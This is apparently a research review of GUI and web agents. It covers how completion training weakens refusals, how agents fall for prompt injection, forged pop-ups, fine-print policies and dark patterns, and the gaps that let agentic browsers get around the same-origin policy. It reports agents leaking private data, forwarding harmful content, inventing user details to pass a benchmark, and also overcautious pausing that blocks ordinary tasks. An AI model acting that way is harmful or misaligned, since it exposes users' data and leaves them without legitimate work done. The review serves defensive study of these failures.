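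The team measured ability on 165 tasks from WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of realistic websites. To measure safety, they built WebDojo, a set of seven mock websites including a shop, a forum and an email service, and used 63 harmful tasks such as buying illegal goods or posting abuse. The agents read the pages' HTML rather than screenshots.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
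|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

All three models completed far more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but only Llama refused fewer. GLM's refusals rose from two tasks to three, and Qwen's from two to eight. Safety training can't have been protecting users from GLM and Qwen before fine-tuning, since they refused almost nothing. Qwen originally neither refused nor completed 52 of the 63 harmful tasks, which suggests that it mostly failed because it couldn't operate the websites. Greater ability therefore probably explains much of the increase in GLM and Qwen. It also explains some of Llama's, because Llama completed 24 more harmful tasks but refused only 15 fewer.

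Hahm and colleagues' results for agents that write and run code are stronger evidence of lost caution. After fine-tuning, the share of harmful tasks Llama carried out rose from 43.4% to 66.1%, and its refusals fell from 15.2% to 2.6%. A general gain in ability is an unlikely explanation, because its success on ordinary tasks stayed at 71.8%. Refusals also fell in the other four models tested on code, but by very different amounts. In the two closed models, they fell from 40.1% to 37.0% for GPT-4o-mini and from 19.9% to 3.2% for Gemini-2.0-flash.

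The web agents' standard instructions included "try your best not to reject user's demand". This probably lowered refusal rates throughout, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to how the same models would behave under neutral instructions. The instruction alone doesn't explain why Llama changed, though fine-tuning may have made it follow such instructions more faithfully. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

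In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how harmless training examples can weaken refusal in chat models. They altered harmless requests so that a model tended to refuse them, then trained it to give the original helpful answers. The model learned to comply instead of refusing, and sometimes extended this change to harmful requests. It did so only when the training shifted its behaviour a lot and it could not easily recognise the altered requests as a special case. In one test, the model complied with 69% of harmful requests when both conditions held, but 5% when it could easily recognise the altered requests.

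Ordinary harmless data did only modest damage in their experiments. Most web-navigation examples probably resemble that data, since a model has little reason to refuse to search for a map or update an account. This mechanism may therefore explain only part of the loss that Hahm and colleagues measured.

### Restoring refusals with a prefix

Hahm and colleagues noticed that the first few words of a response largely determine whether the model refuses. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on WebDojo began with "I cannot". After fine-tuning, the model gave much higher probability to opening words that start an action. The researchers therefore tried writing the first words of the model's response themselves.

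Starting each response with "I can't" made the fine-tuned Llama agent refuse every harmful WebDojo task, up from none in that run. But it also refused harmless tasks, a problem called over-refusal that would make the agent useless for many people. Its success rate fell from 22.4% to 10.3% on ordinary web tasks and from 84.3% to 46.8% on ordinary coding tasks.

Their better method, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for an opening that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In the web tests it worked as follows:

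1. A capable model such as GPT-4o proposes five openings.
2. The agent tries each one on seven harmful and seven harmless tasks.
3. Each opening earns a score for refusing the harmful tasks and another for not refusing the harmless ones.
4. If the best total is high enough, the top openings serve as examples for the next round of proposals.
5. After 20 rounds, the developer keeps the opening with the highest total.

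The opening chosen for Llama was a general statement about helping with constructive tasks and refusing harmful ones. Across the models, PING raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by an average of 68.3 percentage points on web tasks and 44.6 on code tasks, while the success rate on ordinary tasks fell by an average of 1.8 points. With PING, the Llama web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks and completed 9.5%.

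The prefix's position mattered a great deal. When the researchers optimised a similar text and placed it at the end of the user's request, the same agent refused only 14.3%. They also found that the model's internal activity still registered words such as "hacking tools" as harmful after fine-tuning, but this signal had faded by the time the response began. The prefix restored it. Sun and colleagues' phone study found a similar pattern in behaviour, as its specialised models could often identify harmful tasks that they went on to perform.

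PING needs no retraining, but the Llama agent using it still refused only 35.6% of harmful coding tasks. Someone who downloads the model can also leave out the prefix, as with any other guardrail. And because the search for prefixes rewards refusing harmful requests, it doesn't teach an agent to leave an optional passport field blank during a legitimate booking.

### Reinforcement learning for search

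Yang and colleagues looked for a similar loss in models trained with reinforcement learning to answer questions using a search engine. They rewarded Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters for correct final answers and proper formatting. On ordinary harmful requests, the trained models' refusal scores were within about a point of the originals', so a developer who ran only this test would have found no problem.

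The difference appeared when the model began searching before it had a chance to refuse. The safety of its search queries was then up to about 69% lower than that of the original models, and it often made several harmful searches in a row. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which favours queries that closely match the user's request, whereas earlier safety training had taught the models to redirect harmful requests towards safer searches.

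They then subtracted a penalty from the reward, in the same form as the λ example. The more the model's internal state before a search resembled its state before harmful searches, the larger the penalty. The penalty restored safety to roughly the original level with little effect on accuracy, although the team tested it only against the condition that had revealed the problem. The training used only harmless questions, yet about 10% of Qwen's queries and 14% of Llama's incurred some penalty. The models therefore received regular feedback, unlike the agents that Dong and colleagues trained on rare hazards.

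Most GUI agents also act before they have seen everything relevant. An agent may open a site, log in and fill in half a form before the harmful part of a task becomes visible. The search experiment suggests that refusals at the first step poorly predict later behaviour, but it used text queries rather than clicks on a screen.

### Tests on screenshot-based agents in 2026

Kang and colleagues ran the closest available test of completion training on an agent that sees only screenshots. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on different mixtures of trajectories for the same number of steps. The mixtures drew on ordinary successes, 460 examples in which the agent avoided a hazard and still finished the task, and 81 in which it refused. The team measured ability on OSWorld and safety on OS-BLIND, a benchmark in which harmless-looking instructions lead to harm in a risky setting.

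| Training | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND harms avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary successes only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Successes and hazard avoidance | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Successes and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning for completion | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Training on successes alone made the agent more capable but left its safety almost unchanged, because it had little caution to lose. Adding the other two kinds of example raised harm avoidance by about 60 points, and nearly all of that gain depended on the 81 refusals, about 3% of the trajectories. OS-BLIND scores don't separate deliberate refusals from failures to finish, but reduced ability is unlikely to explain the gain because OSWorld scores stayed level.

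Two other open agents, EvoCUA-32B and OpenCUA-72B, each avoided harm in only 2.3% of OS-BLIND cases.

The last row of the table shows that reinforcement learning for completion removed only two points of the safety gain. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports similar persistence in agents that use simulated tools. Plaut trained four open models first for safety and then for helpfulness, and 84% of the safety gain remained. The second stage penalised drift from the safety-trained model, which probably helped preserve the gain. Before this training, all 19 open models that Plaut examined typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information.

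The two studies found different relationships between safety and helpfulness. In Plaut's experiments, safer models were consistently less helpful, and training for both goals only moved a model along the same trade-off. Kang and colleagues improved both together. Their hazard examples, which show how to finish a task safely, may explain some of the difference. When the researchers replaced those examples with more refusals, harm avoidance stayed at about 67% but OSWorld success fell to 43.2%.

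Training for task completion can coincide with better safety. Qwen-CUA completed more tasks than Qwen3.7 on OSWorld-Verified (86.2% against 73.3%), and attacks through on-screen content succeeded less often against it (16.4% against 36.6%). The developers changed many things between the two models, so the reward may not have caused the drop in successful attacks. But a planted instruction usually diverts an agent from the user's task, so a reward for finishing that task gives the agent some incentive to ignore the instruction. Typing an unnecessary passport number into a booking form doesn't interfere with the booking, so the same reward gives the agent no incentive to leave the field empty.

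## What happens when a GUI agent meets a deceptive or hostile screen?

An agent trained only to finish tasks still has to decide which parts of a screen to believe. A screenshot of a hotel's booking page may include the booking site's buttons, the hotel's description, reviews by strangers, another company's advert and a notification from the user's email. Ordinary software receives these through separate channels and can treat them differently, but a screenshot combines them into one image without marking who wrote each part. A web page can also draw a box that looks just like a warning from the operating system.

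The agent's actions are also hard to judge from outside. A click is only a pair of coordinates, and its effect depends on what is at that point. Clicking "Continue" might open the next page, accept a subscription or send a passport number to a stranger. Typing has the same problem. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) added a credit score box to a page where airline passengers look up a booking. The box was styled like the real ones but sent its contents to a third party. Filling it in looked like normal form-filling, and the only warning sign was that an airline doesn't need a credit score to find a booking.

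### Six attacks on six agents in 2025

That page was one of 234 in the study. The researchers chose 39 tasks on 19 real websites, including airlines, car-hire firms, health services and government offices, and altered each one in six ways:

- Fine-print injection: a privacy policy pops up before the task ends, with commands buried in the text and wording that makes the data collection look legitimate.
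- Irrelevant field: the form has an extra box for sensitive data that the task doesn't need.
- Phishing link: a link leads to a new page that requests unrelated private information.
- Deceptive default: the form arrives with a paid VIP membership already switched on.
- Manipulative friction: emotional wording urges the visitor to switch the membership on, and a pop-up argues against cancelling it.
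- Denial of service: a misleading link freezes the page each time the agent clicks it.

The agents were OpenAI's Operator and five general models working through Browser Use, an open-source scaffold. Each received a fictional user's details, including income, credit score and health insurance number, and an instruction to act as a "privacy-conscious" agent. An attack counted as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as submitting the form with the membership still selected. The models all date from 2024 or early 2025.

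| Agent | Fine print | Irrelevant field | Phishing link | Deceptive default | Tasks completed (lowest and highest of the six conditions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 18% | 8% | 0% | 74% | 26–51% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 23% | 38% | 97% | 97–100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 77% | 38% | 87% | 82–92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 26% | 3% | 100% | 74–100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 18% | 5% | 95% | 69–87% |
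| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 26% | 28% | 100% | 74–95% |

For every agent except Claude, fine print worked better than a bare request for private data. Chen, Ma and colleagues offer two explanations. The policy gives a reason for the request, such as verifying the user's identity, so the command seems to be part of the task. Agents may also give all visible text equal weight, whereas people skim legal documents. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because the fine-print pages differed from the others in both wording and layout. Skimming didn't protect people much, since nearly all the study's human participants accepted the malicious policies.

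Manipulative friction succeeded in at most 3% of cases, but the agents didn't necessarily recognize it as manipulation. A deceptive default works when the agent leaves a switch alone, while the friction attack works only when the agent turns one on. An agent that ignored every switch its task didn't mention would therefore fall for every deceptive default and avoid every friction attack, and the five general models came close to this pattern.

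Operator resisted best, but it stopped or asked for confirmation whenever it met potentially sensitive information, even when the task plainly required that information. On the phishing-link pages, it never gave data away but finished only 10 of 39 tasks. It might have finished more with a real user there to answer its questions.

A fairer comparison uses the protected completion rate, the share of tasks that an agent finishes without being manipulated or leaking data. The paper doesn't report this rate, but its figures give a range. On the fine-print pages, GPT-4o completed 38 tasks and fell for 26 attacks, so it finished 12 or 13 tasks safely. Operator completed 19 and fell for seven, so it finished between 12 and 19 safely. Operator's caution therefore reduced safe completions by at most one task on those pages. The reduction was much larger on the phishing-link pages, where GPT-4o finished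 24 tasks safely and Operator only 10.

### Dark patterns avoided by accident

Tang and colleagues tested a wider range of manipulative designs. They built 16 mock websites for shopping, social media and video streaming, each containing a single dark pattern. Of the six agents they tested, four were general models running in Browser Use, and two, Operator and Claude Computer Use, were built for operating screens. The researchers recorded whether each agent avoided the manipulation and read its written reasoning to see whether it had noticed.

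The agents avoided many of the patterns without noticing them. No agent recognised more than six of the 16, and most recognised three or four. Yet all six agents resisted false urgency, claims of scarcity, appeals to popularity and shaming. Their reasoning suggests that this was luck rather than judgement. On a page designed to play on emotions, GPT-4o explained only that it had picked the first item with a reasonable price. If the manipulative option had come first, the same habit might have led the agent to choose it.

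Agents that noticed a deception didn't reliably avoid the harm when doing so took an extra step. The two agents that noticed a pre-ticked data-sharing box left it ticked, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed that the shop had added a duplicate item to the basket but went on to the checkout.

Only the two purpose-built agents stopped to ask the user about a suspicious step. Claude Computer Use paused before accepting terms of service, and Operator also paused before creating an account or sharing a location. Operator avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and paused at the other five. Three of the general models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each failed on six. The researchers had told every agent that it could end a task early, but the general models did so only when they thought the task was impossible.

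Tang and colleagues attribute the pauses to safety policies that the developers had added for sensitive actions. This supports the view that an agent's caution has to be built in. But the study tested only one website per pattern, which is too few to show how reliable that caution was. Operator paused at the one page with a harmful default, yet in the fine-print study it left the paid membership switched on in 29 of 39 cases.

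### Harm from harmless instructions

By 2026, researchers had begun testing for harm that can occur without a malicious user or a planted command. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduced OS-BLIND, the benchmark that Kang and colleagues used to compare mixtures of training data. It has 300 hand-written tasks on an Ubuntu desktop. In 159 tasks, the danger is already on the screen, such as a phishing site or a fake pop-up. In the other 141, the agent causes the harm by carrying out the instruction, for example by forwarding someone outside the company a document that contains confidential passwords.

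The researchers ran each task three times and counted an attack as successful if the agent did something harmful in any of the three. Visiting a phishing site counted only if the agent submitted personal information there. For pop-ups, they counted a click on the option that meant trusting the message.

| Agent | All tasks (300) | Credential phishing (64) | Pop-ups (50) | Data exfiltration (25) |
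|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 48.0% | 57.8% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.0% | 75.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 95.0% | 98.4% | 100% | 96.0% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 97.7% | 100% | 100% | 96.0% |

These rates count the worst of three runs, so they are higher than the risk in a single run. The difference is modest for Claude 4.5 Opus. It caused harm in at least one run on 144 tasks, and on most of these (89) it did so in all three runs. Its average rate for a single run is therefore between 36% and 42%.

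The open agents never explicitly refused a task. When the Claude models refused, they almost always did so at the first step. They rarely reconsidered later, even when harmful content was still on the screen.

Both Claude models date from 2025. OS-BLIND deliberately collects dangerous situations, so a 48% rate on it does not mean that half of ordinary tasks end in harm.

### Forged system messages

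In *MMA-SafetyBench*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied one kind of deception in more depth. They inserted forged alerts, permission requests and administrative notices into recorded tasks, then asked nine models for their next action. Of the 1,083 recordings, 692 come from websites, desktops and phones, and the rest involve documents and video.

The original test was unfair to the models. The system prompt for desktop tasks instructed them to trust on-screen prompts, and the one for phones told them to deal with urgent messages without asking the user. The researchers therefore repeated the test with neutral prompts, which told the models not to treat pop-ups and alerts as higher-priority instructions. In a separate test, they added a short safety instruction before the original prompts. For each interface below, the first figure is the attack success rate with the neutral prompt and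 the second is the rate with the safety instruction.

| Model | Websites (200) | Desktop (209) | Phone (283) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 21.0% / 6.5% | 37.3% / 17.2% | 28.6% / 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5% / 4.5% | 65.1% / 20.1% | 24.4% / 5.0% |
| GPT-5 | 40.0% / 9.5% | 67.0% / 29.2% | 41.0% / 9.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 48.0% / 17.5% | 76.1% / 46.9% | 69.3% / 25.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 53.5% / 19.5% | 72.3% / 45.0% | 45.9% / 23.3% |

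Across all nine models and all five types of material, the average was 55.2% with the original prompts, 50.6% with the neutral ones and 19.5% with the safety instruction. The biased prompts therefore explain only a small part of the problem. The models resisted many more attacks when given the safety instruction, which suggests that they were often able to resist but didn't do so by default. Even with the instruction, GPT-5 chose the attacker's button in more than a quarter of the desktop cases.

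An attack counted as successful on these three interfaces if the model proposed a click inside the malicious button. The clicks were never carried out, so the rates measure bad decisions rather than damage. They can also understate the risk when a model clicks inaccurately. In one desktop case, a model's output included a plan to press a forged "Authorize" button, but its coordinates missed the button. When Cui and colleagues also counted cases where the attack had changed the model's intended action or derailed its task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's desktop rate with the original prompts rose from 42.6% to 79.0%.

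### Injection results in system cards

Newer models are much better at ignoring planted instructions, at least in Anthropic's own tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, gives results for computer-use environments. With extended thinking on, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6, 12.0% against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.43% against Mythos Preview. In browser tests without added safeguards, one attack in 148 succeeded against Mythos Preview.

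That is a roughly fortyfold reduction from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview on the same test. These results can't be compared directly with the 74% Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored on fine print in 2025, because the attacks and the scaffold were different.

Progress since then has been less even. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 ranks the model between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on computer-use safety, although it achieved the best result up to then on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 were in resisting injection, including in computer and browser use. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card for the next pair of models, describes a further improvement. But according to Anthropic's own summary, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious computer-use requests about as often as other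 recent Claude models, so resistance to injection can evidently improve without more frequent refusal of users' harmful requests.

An attack's chance of success depends on the number of attempts as well as the model. An attacker can put the same text on thousands of pages, or revise it after each failure. On ART, another injection benchmark, attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded 0.6% of the time with one attempt and 4.8% with 100. Another reported figure for a single attempt is 0.1%, so the exact rates are uncertain. Gemini models were the most vulnerable of the 14 tested, with rates of up to 75.6% after 100 attempts. That comparison dates from spring 2026 and doesn't cover Google's newest models.

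### Failures that training could have prevented

Researchers can separate the model's contribution from the product's by changing one and holding the other fixed. The fine-print study varied the model, comparing five general models that shared a scaffold and the same style of prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typed private data into irrelevant fields on 77% of pages, and none of the other four did so on more than 26%. Because the scaffold was the same, something in how the companies built their models must explain the gap.

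Better reasoning explains some differences of this kind. In OS-BLIND, Claude 4.5 Opus dismissed many fake pop-ups after working out that the browser could not have produced them, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet believed they were real. But on harassment, risky financial sites and deceptive agreements, the number of tasks failed in all three runs was no lower for Opus, the stronger model.

Ding and colleagues read the trajectories to find out why. In some tasks, Opus recognised the problem and carried on. It read an abusive message word for word and then forwarded it. It identified a site as a gambling platform and then wrote a trading strategy guide for it. The researchers conclude that the models had learned not to write harmful material themselves, but had not learned to avoid helping with it. Training on examples of refusing to help could plausibly fix this.

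In other tasks, both Claude models followed a project's instructions to run setup scripts without ever opening the scripts to see what they did. When a suspicious script arrived on its own as an email attachment, Opus opened the file and spotted the malicious code. But it didn't check when the script came inside a tidy, professional-looking project. This too looks like a gap in training, since Opus could already do this kind of check.

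The most direct evidence comes from Kang and colleagues' training experiment, in which a small set of refusal examples sharply reduced harm on OS-BLIND. Many of the open agents' failures on this benchmark could therefore probably have been avoided with a little safety training. Instructions alone help such agents less. On 50 especially hard tasks, a safety prompt cut Opus's failure rate from 100% to 50% but left EvoCUA-8B's at 100%.

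### Failures of product design

OS-BLIND also allows a comparison of the same model in different scaffolds. Some products split the work between two models, one that plans and one that operates the screen. When Ding and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet operate the screen while GPT-5 planned, the attack success rate rose from 73.0% to 92.7%.

The cause seems to be that the planner splits the task into small steps, which removes the context that Sonnet's training relied on. A model asked to log in to a bank through a link in an email has a chance to notice that the link is suspicious, but not if it is only told to type a username into a box. On 43 tasks that Sonnet had consistently refused when working alone, it caused harm in 27.9% when rerun with the user's original request and in 79.1% when given the planner's steps instead.

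Larger steps also helped the planner detect danger. In a sample of 80 tasks, it refused 5 when it had to split each task into up to ten small steps and 15 when it handed over the whole task at once.

A second design problem affects agentic browsers, web browsers with a built-in AI agent. Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, a rule that stops one website from reading or changing another's content. It protects a user who has a bank account open in one tab and a malicious site in the next. It also applies when one site embeds part of another, such as an advert. An agent that can read both sites and act on either can bypass this rule by carrying information between them.

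Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. Four gave their agents access to embedded content from other sites: ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet. In Atlas, the researchers made the agent copy content from one site into a form on another. This worked in both directions, so a malicious advert could have taken information from the page around it.

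The other three browsers met the technical conditions for the same theft, but their agents refused to follow the instructions on the test page. The researchers used only simple instructions, in a scenario where the user asked the agent to do what the page said. Atlas's compliance is therefore less surprising, and OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. The other agents' refusals are also weak evidence that they would resist more sophisticated attacks.

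Better training could make those refusals more common and the theft rarer, but the agents would still be able to commit it because the products give them the access. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that OpenAI has acknowledged that models can't be perfectly protected against injection. Some of the agents' access seems hard to justify. The agents in Atlas and Claude for Chrome could read passwords that the screen showed only as dots, and Claude for Chrome could run its own code inside any page.

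Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis. The security firm demonstrated data theft and confusion between login sessions in unnamed products, and its main recommendation was to extend the same-origin policy to agents.

Memory also carries information between sites, even without an injection. Some of the browsers let their agents draw on earlier conversations, which mixed facts from different websites. If a user once visited a fake bank page, the agent might later give the fake bank's phone number as the real one. Even a model that spotted the fraud at the time may no longer be able to tell where the number came from.

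Brave, Edge and Firefox prevented the theft through embedded content by giving their agents less access. Firefox's agent received only the text of the main page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. It could not submit forms, so instructions hidden in that text could not make it do so. This also ruled out useful tasks that require submitting a form, such as booking a hotel room.

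## Why are privacy safeguards left out of agent development?

Some safeguards take little effort to build, as Fara-1.5's small set of refusal examples and Firefox's restricted agent show. It is harder to establish why other developers leave them out, because companies rarely explain what they chose not to build. Technical reports describe some of the relevant practices, and interviews record some developers' reasons, but linking a documented practice to a privacy failure usually requires inference.

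### What developers have told researchers

Nobody appears to have published an interview or survey study of people who build GUI agents. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied GUI agents in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, but they interviewed 14 users and analysed 221 Reddit posts. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) draws on interviews with developers of software engineering agents.

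The closest evidence comes from two broader studies, neither of which singles out GUI agents. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, whose agents handled work such as customer support and IT. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, then focused on 86 systems that were in use or being piloted. Most of the surveyed systems worked mainly with text.

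In both studies, privacy was a lower priority than making the agent work. When 29 of the survey respondents ranked five groups of challenges, 37.9% put core technical performance first, and the group that includes privacy came fourth. Yet 69% of the systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data. Pan and colleagues think that group ranked low partly because about half of the agents serve a company's own employees and many have human supervision.

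The IBM developers prioritized risks that threatened their product and considered end users' privacy later, along with job losses. Fourteen of the 35 did worry about agents exposing company or customer information, and one ranked the exposure of personal data highly because clients were always concerned about it. Privacy seems to have counted most when a client asked for it. Similarly, *Privy* (2025), a study of people who design consumer AI products, reports that practitioners felt little obligation unless privacy experts explicitly raised a concern.

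Lee and colleagues recruited only developers who had already worked on such risks, so typical developers may pay them less attention. The study also covers a single company and relies on participants' accounts of their own work.

### Benchmarks that count completion

Chen and colleagues criticised how researchers evaluate GUI agents as well as how developers train them. Most tests measure whether the agent finishes its task and how quickly. Existing safety measures mainly address immediate security risks rather than what a particular person would want to keep private. A developer who tunes an agent to these tests may never see its score fall when it discloses too much.

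Microsoft's WebTailBench went further and penalised caution. Released with Fara-7B in November 2025, it contains 609 web tasks, such as booking tickets and buying lists of items. An automated verifier judged each attempt. Awadallah and colleagues later acknowledged that the verifier marked agents down for stopping at a page that asked for the customer's details, even when an agent could continue only by inventing them. An agent that typed a made-up name and phone number could therefore outscore one that stopped, as Microsoft had trained Fara-7B to do.

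Version 1.5, released in 2026, corrected this. Stopping at a critical point now counts as success if the agent can't legitimately finish without information it hasn't been given. The developers also updated 270 tasks that had old dates or ambiguous wording. They now report two scores: process success, for taking the right steps up to the critical point, and outcome success, which also requires the right final result.

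The new version no longer penalises this kind of caution, but it does little to reward asking. No user is present during the test, so when a Fara-1.5 model asks a question, the test software sends a fixed reply telling it to continue without making things up or crossing a critical point. The judge gives no credit for the question. The correction also covers only information that the agent lacks, so it does not address an agent that has the user's passport number and types it into an optional box.

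Benchmarks also influence what goes into training. Awadallah and colleagues tried different proportions of data for Fara-1.5 and kept the mixture that scored highest on agent tasks without weakening core skills such as locating buttons. Their stated criteria for this choice don't mention safety, although they did include safety data. This shows that completion scores can influence training, but it is only an inference that they lead developers to leave out privacy safeguards.

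Benchmarks explain less about why privacy safeguards are left out when companies build products on someone else's model. Pan and colleagues found that 75% of teams used no formal benchmark and relied instead on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product with real users.

### Training tasks that avoid private screens

*Fara-7B* uses training tasks chosen so that an agent could finish them without logging in or getting past a paywall. The tasks were also meant to be clear, useful and easy to check automatically. When these criteria weren't enforced, up to 29% of the proposed tasks were impossible or uncheckable. ByteDance likewise removed sites that require a login when it chose general web tasks for UI-TARS-2.

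Developers have good reasons to avoid logins. A half-trained agent could do real damage in someone's account, and a purchase or message on a live site affects other people. When Microsoft collected data for Fara-1.5 on live sites, it used a filter to check each question the agent asked a simulated user. If the question concerned, for example, an account registration, a real checkout or identity details, the system stopped the attempt and discarded it, partly to avoid legal exposure. But precautions like these also keep inboxes, bank pages and medical forms out of the training data, and an agent would need to learn discretion on those screens.

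Synthetic websites can fill part of this gap. Awadallah and colleagues built six, covering email, calendars, media streaming, marketplaces, scheduling and machine-learning experiments. They recorded people using such services, had a coding agent write a working copy of each with its own database, and corrected the copies over three to five rounds of review. The sites hold fictional people's data, such as that of an employee at a small IT firm, so the agent can practise in a full inbox without seeing anyone's real messages. The six sites supplied 12.8% of the training examples, but none of them is a bank, a clinic or a government office.

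Technical reports document that developers avoid logins, but the effect on privacy is an inference. Training agents on more private screens would not necessarily help, because an agent that has seen thousands of successful logins may enter a password more readily, unless some of the examples show it declining.

### Why privacy is hard to label

A program can easily check whether a booking exists. Microsoft compares the database before and after each attempt on its synthetic sites, and a language model judges whether the agent made all the changes the task required and no others. The same method could reveal that an agent had filled in an optional passport field, but someone would first have to decide that the field should stay empty.

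That decision depends on the person as well as the setting. Chen and colleagues combine contextual integrity with privacy calculus, the theory that people weigh the benefits of disclosing something against the risks. One traveller might give a hotel a passport number in advance to speed up check-in, and another might refuse. Even for ordinary forms, the eight people in Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' study left nearly a third of cases unsettled.

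Ten of the 35 IBM developers reported struggling to assess their agents' risks, partly because they lacked agreed correct answers to test against. One, who worked on a legal and compliance agent, said there was "almost no way" to call an answer correct or incorrect. They were talking about risks in general, so applying their comments to privacy labels is an inference.

Fara-1.5's training data shows one way around the problem. A language model classifies each task by three yes-or-no questions: whether the user authorised the irreversible step, fully specified the task, and supplied the required personal information. The eight possible combinations of answers determine when the agent should stop and ask. The model identifies the required information from the form fields in the screenshots. This makes labelling easy to automate, but it also means that the website's form determines what the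 user has to disclose.

More careful privacy labels take more work, but they are possible. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) marks the private regions in 4,080 screenshots from 241 trajectories and records which of them the task needs. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) objects more fundamentally that consent and contextual integrity assume bounded systems whose actions have a clear author, and that both ideas need rethinking for agents. That may be true of hard cases, but existing theory easily covers a discount page that requires a driver's licence number, and the agent Chen and colleagues tested still got that case wrong.

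### Agents need real data

Chen and colleagues pointed out that many techniques for hiding personal information in prompts don't work for agents because agents need the real details. Deleting everything sensitive would also break some tasks. One IBM developer, whose agent handled bank transactions, noted that customers may legitimately need to see a transaction ID.

The IBM interviews suggest that many developers try to protect data despite this problem. Eleven of the 35 filtered the data going into or out of their agents, in some cases replacing personal information with dummy values. It is only an inference that the problem leads developers to give up on protecting data.

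An agent may need some real data without needing all of it. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, gives the example of an agent that has to check whether an employee is on an event's guest list. The agent could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person. GUI agents usually do something closer to downloading the list, since they send whole screenshots to a model in the cloud.

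### Divided responsibility

Several parties could stop the agent from entering the passport number unnecessarily during the Lisbon booking, but it may still do so because each party relies on another to prevent it. The model's developer may expect the scaffold to ask for permission, while the scaffold's author may expect the model to recognise an improper request. The company offering the agent may accept the default settings, and the user may assume that somebody has checked them.

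Developers of other agents describe this kind of gap. Fifteen of the 35 developers at IBM said they had limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or fell outside their own role. One said that a failure to make the agent reproducible was "basically the organization's responsibility". One team depended on a tool with a known vulnerability, but the team that owned the tool didn't consider fixing it a priority. The developers also disagreed about users' responsibility. One thought an office worker should take the blame when the agent fails, while another objected to firing an employee for an agent's mistake.

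*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern beyond IBM. Developers often use ambiguous prompts to delegate security to the model, or leave it to end users who can't fully assess the risks.

The evidence for GUI agents is less direct, because it comes from settings rather than interviews. For example, Google leaves its scan for hidden instructions off until a developer turns it on. Chen, Liu and colleagues distinguish between the model, which selects an action, and its deployment, which determines which accounts, tools and permissions that action can reach. This division helps explain why nobody can easily take responsibility for all the safeguards. A model's maker can't know whether a click will land in a test shop or a real bank account. The company deploying the agent does know, but often can't retrain the model.

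### The cost of caution

The best-documented reason is that safeguards add engineering work, although the evidence again comes from agents in general. Of the 35 IBM developers, 22 mentioned this work, which continued after release because the risks kept changing. Twelve described a trade-off with the agent's performance, ten mentioned competing business priorities, nine time pressure, and six reduced cost-efficiency. One developer said of an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

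Privacy safeguards can interrupt people using GUI agents. Zhang and colleagues list excessive confirmations among the things that disrupted people's work. Refusing or pausing also lowers completion rates, as it did for Operator on the phishing-link pages. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, PrivacyLens, in which models that leaked less were often less helpful. A company may reasonably fear losing customers to a competitor whose agent asks fewer questions, though no GUI agent developer appears to have said so publicly.

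A preference for speed can also affect the training data. Microsoft had a language model rate the efficiency of each Fara-1.5 attempt from 1 to 5 and kept only attempts rated 4 or 5. Awadallah and colleagues count repeated checks of the page as inefficient. Many such checks waste time, but a second look at a suspicious request could receive the same low rating. A separate check protects pauses at critical points, so the risk is to other kinds of hesitation.

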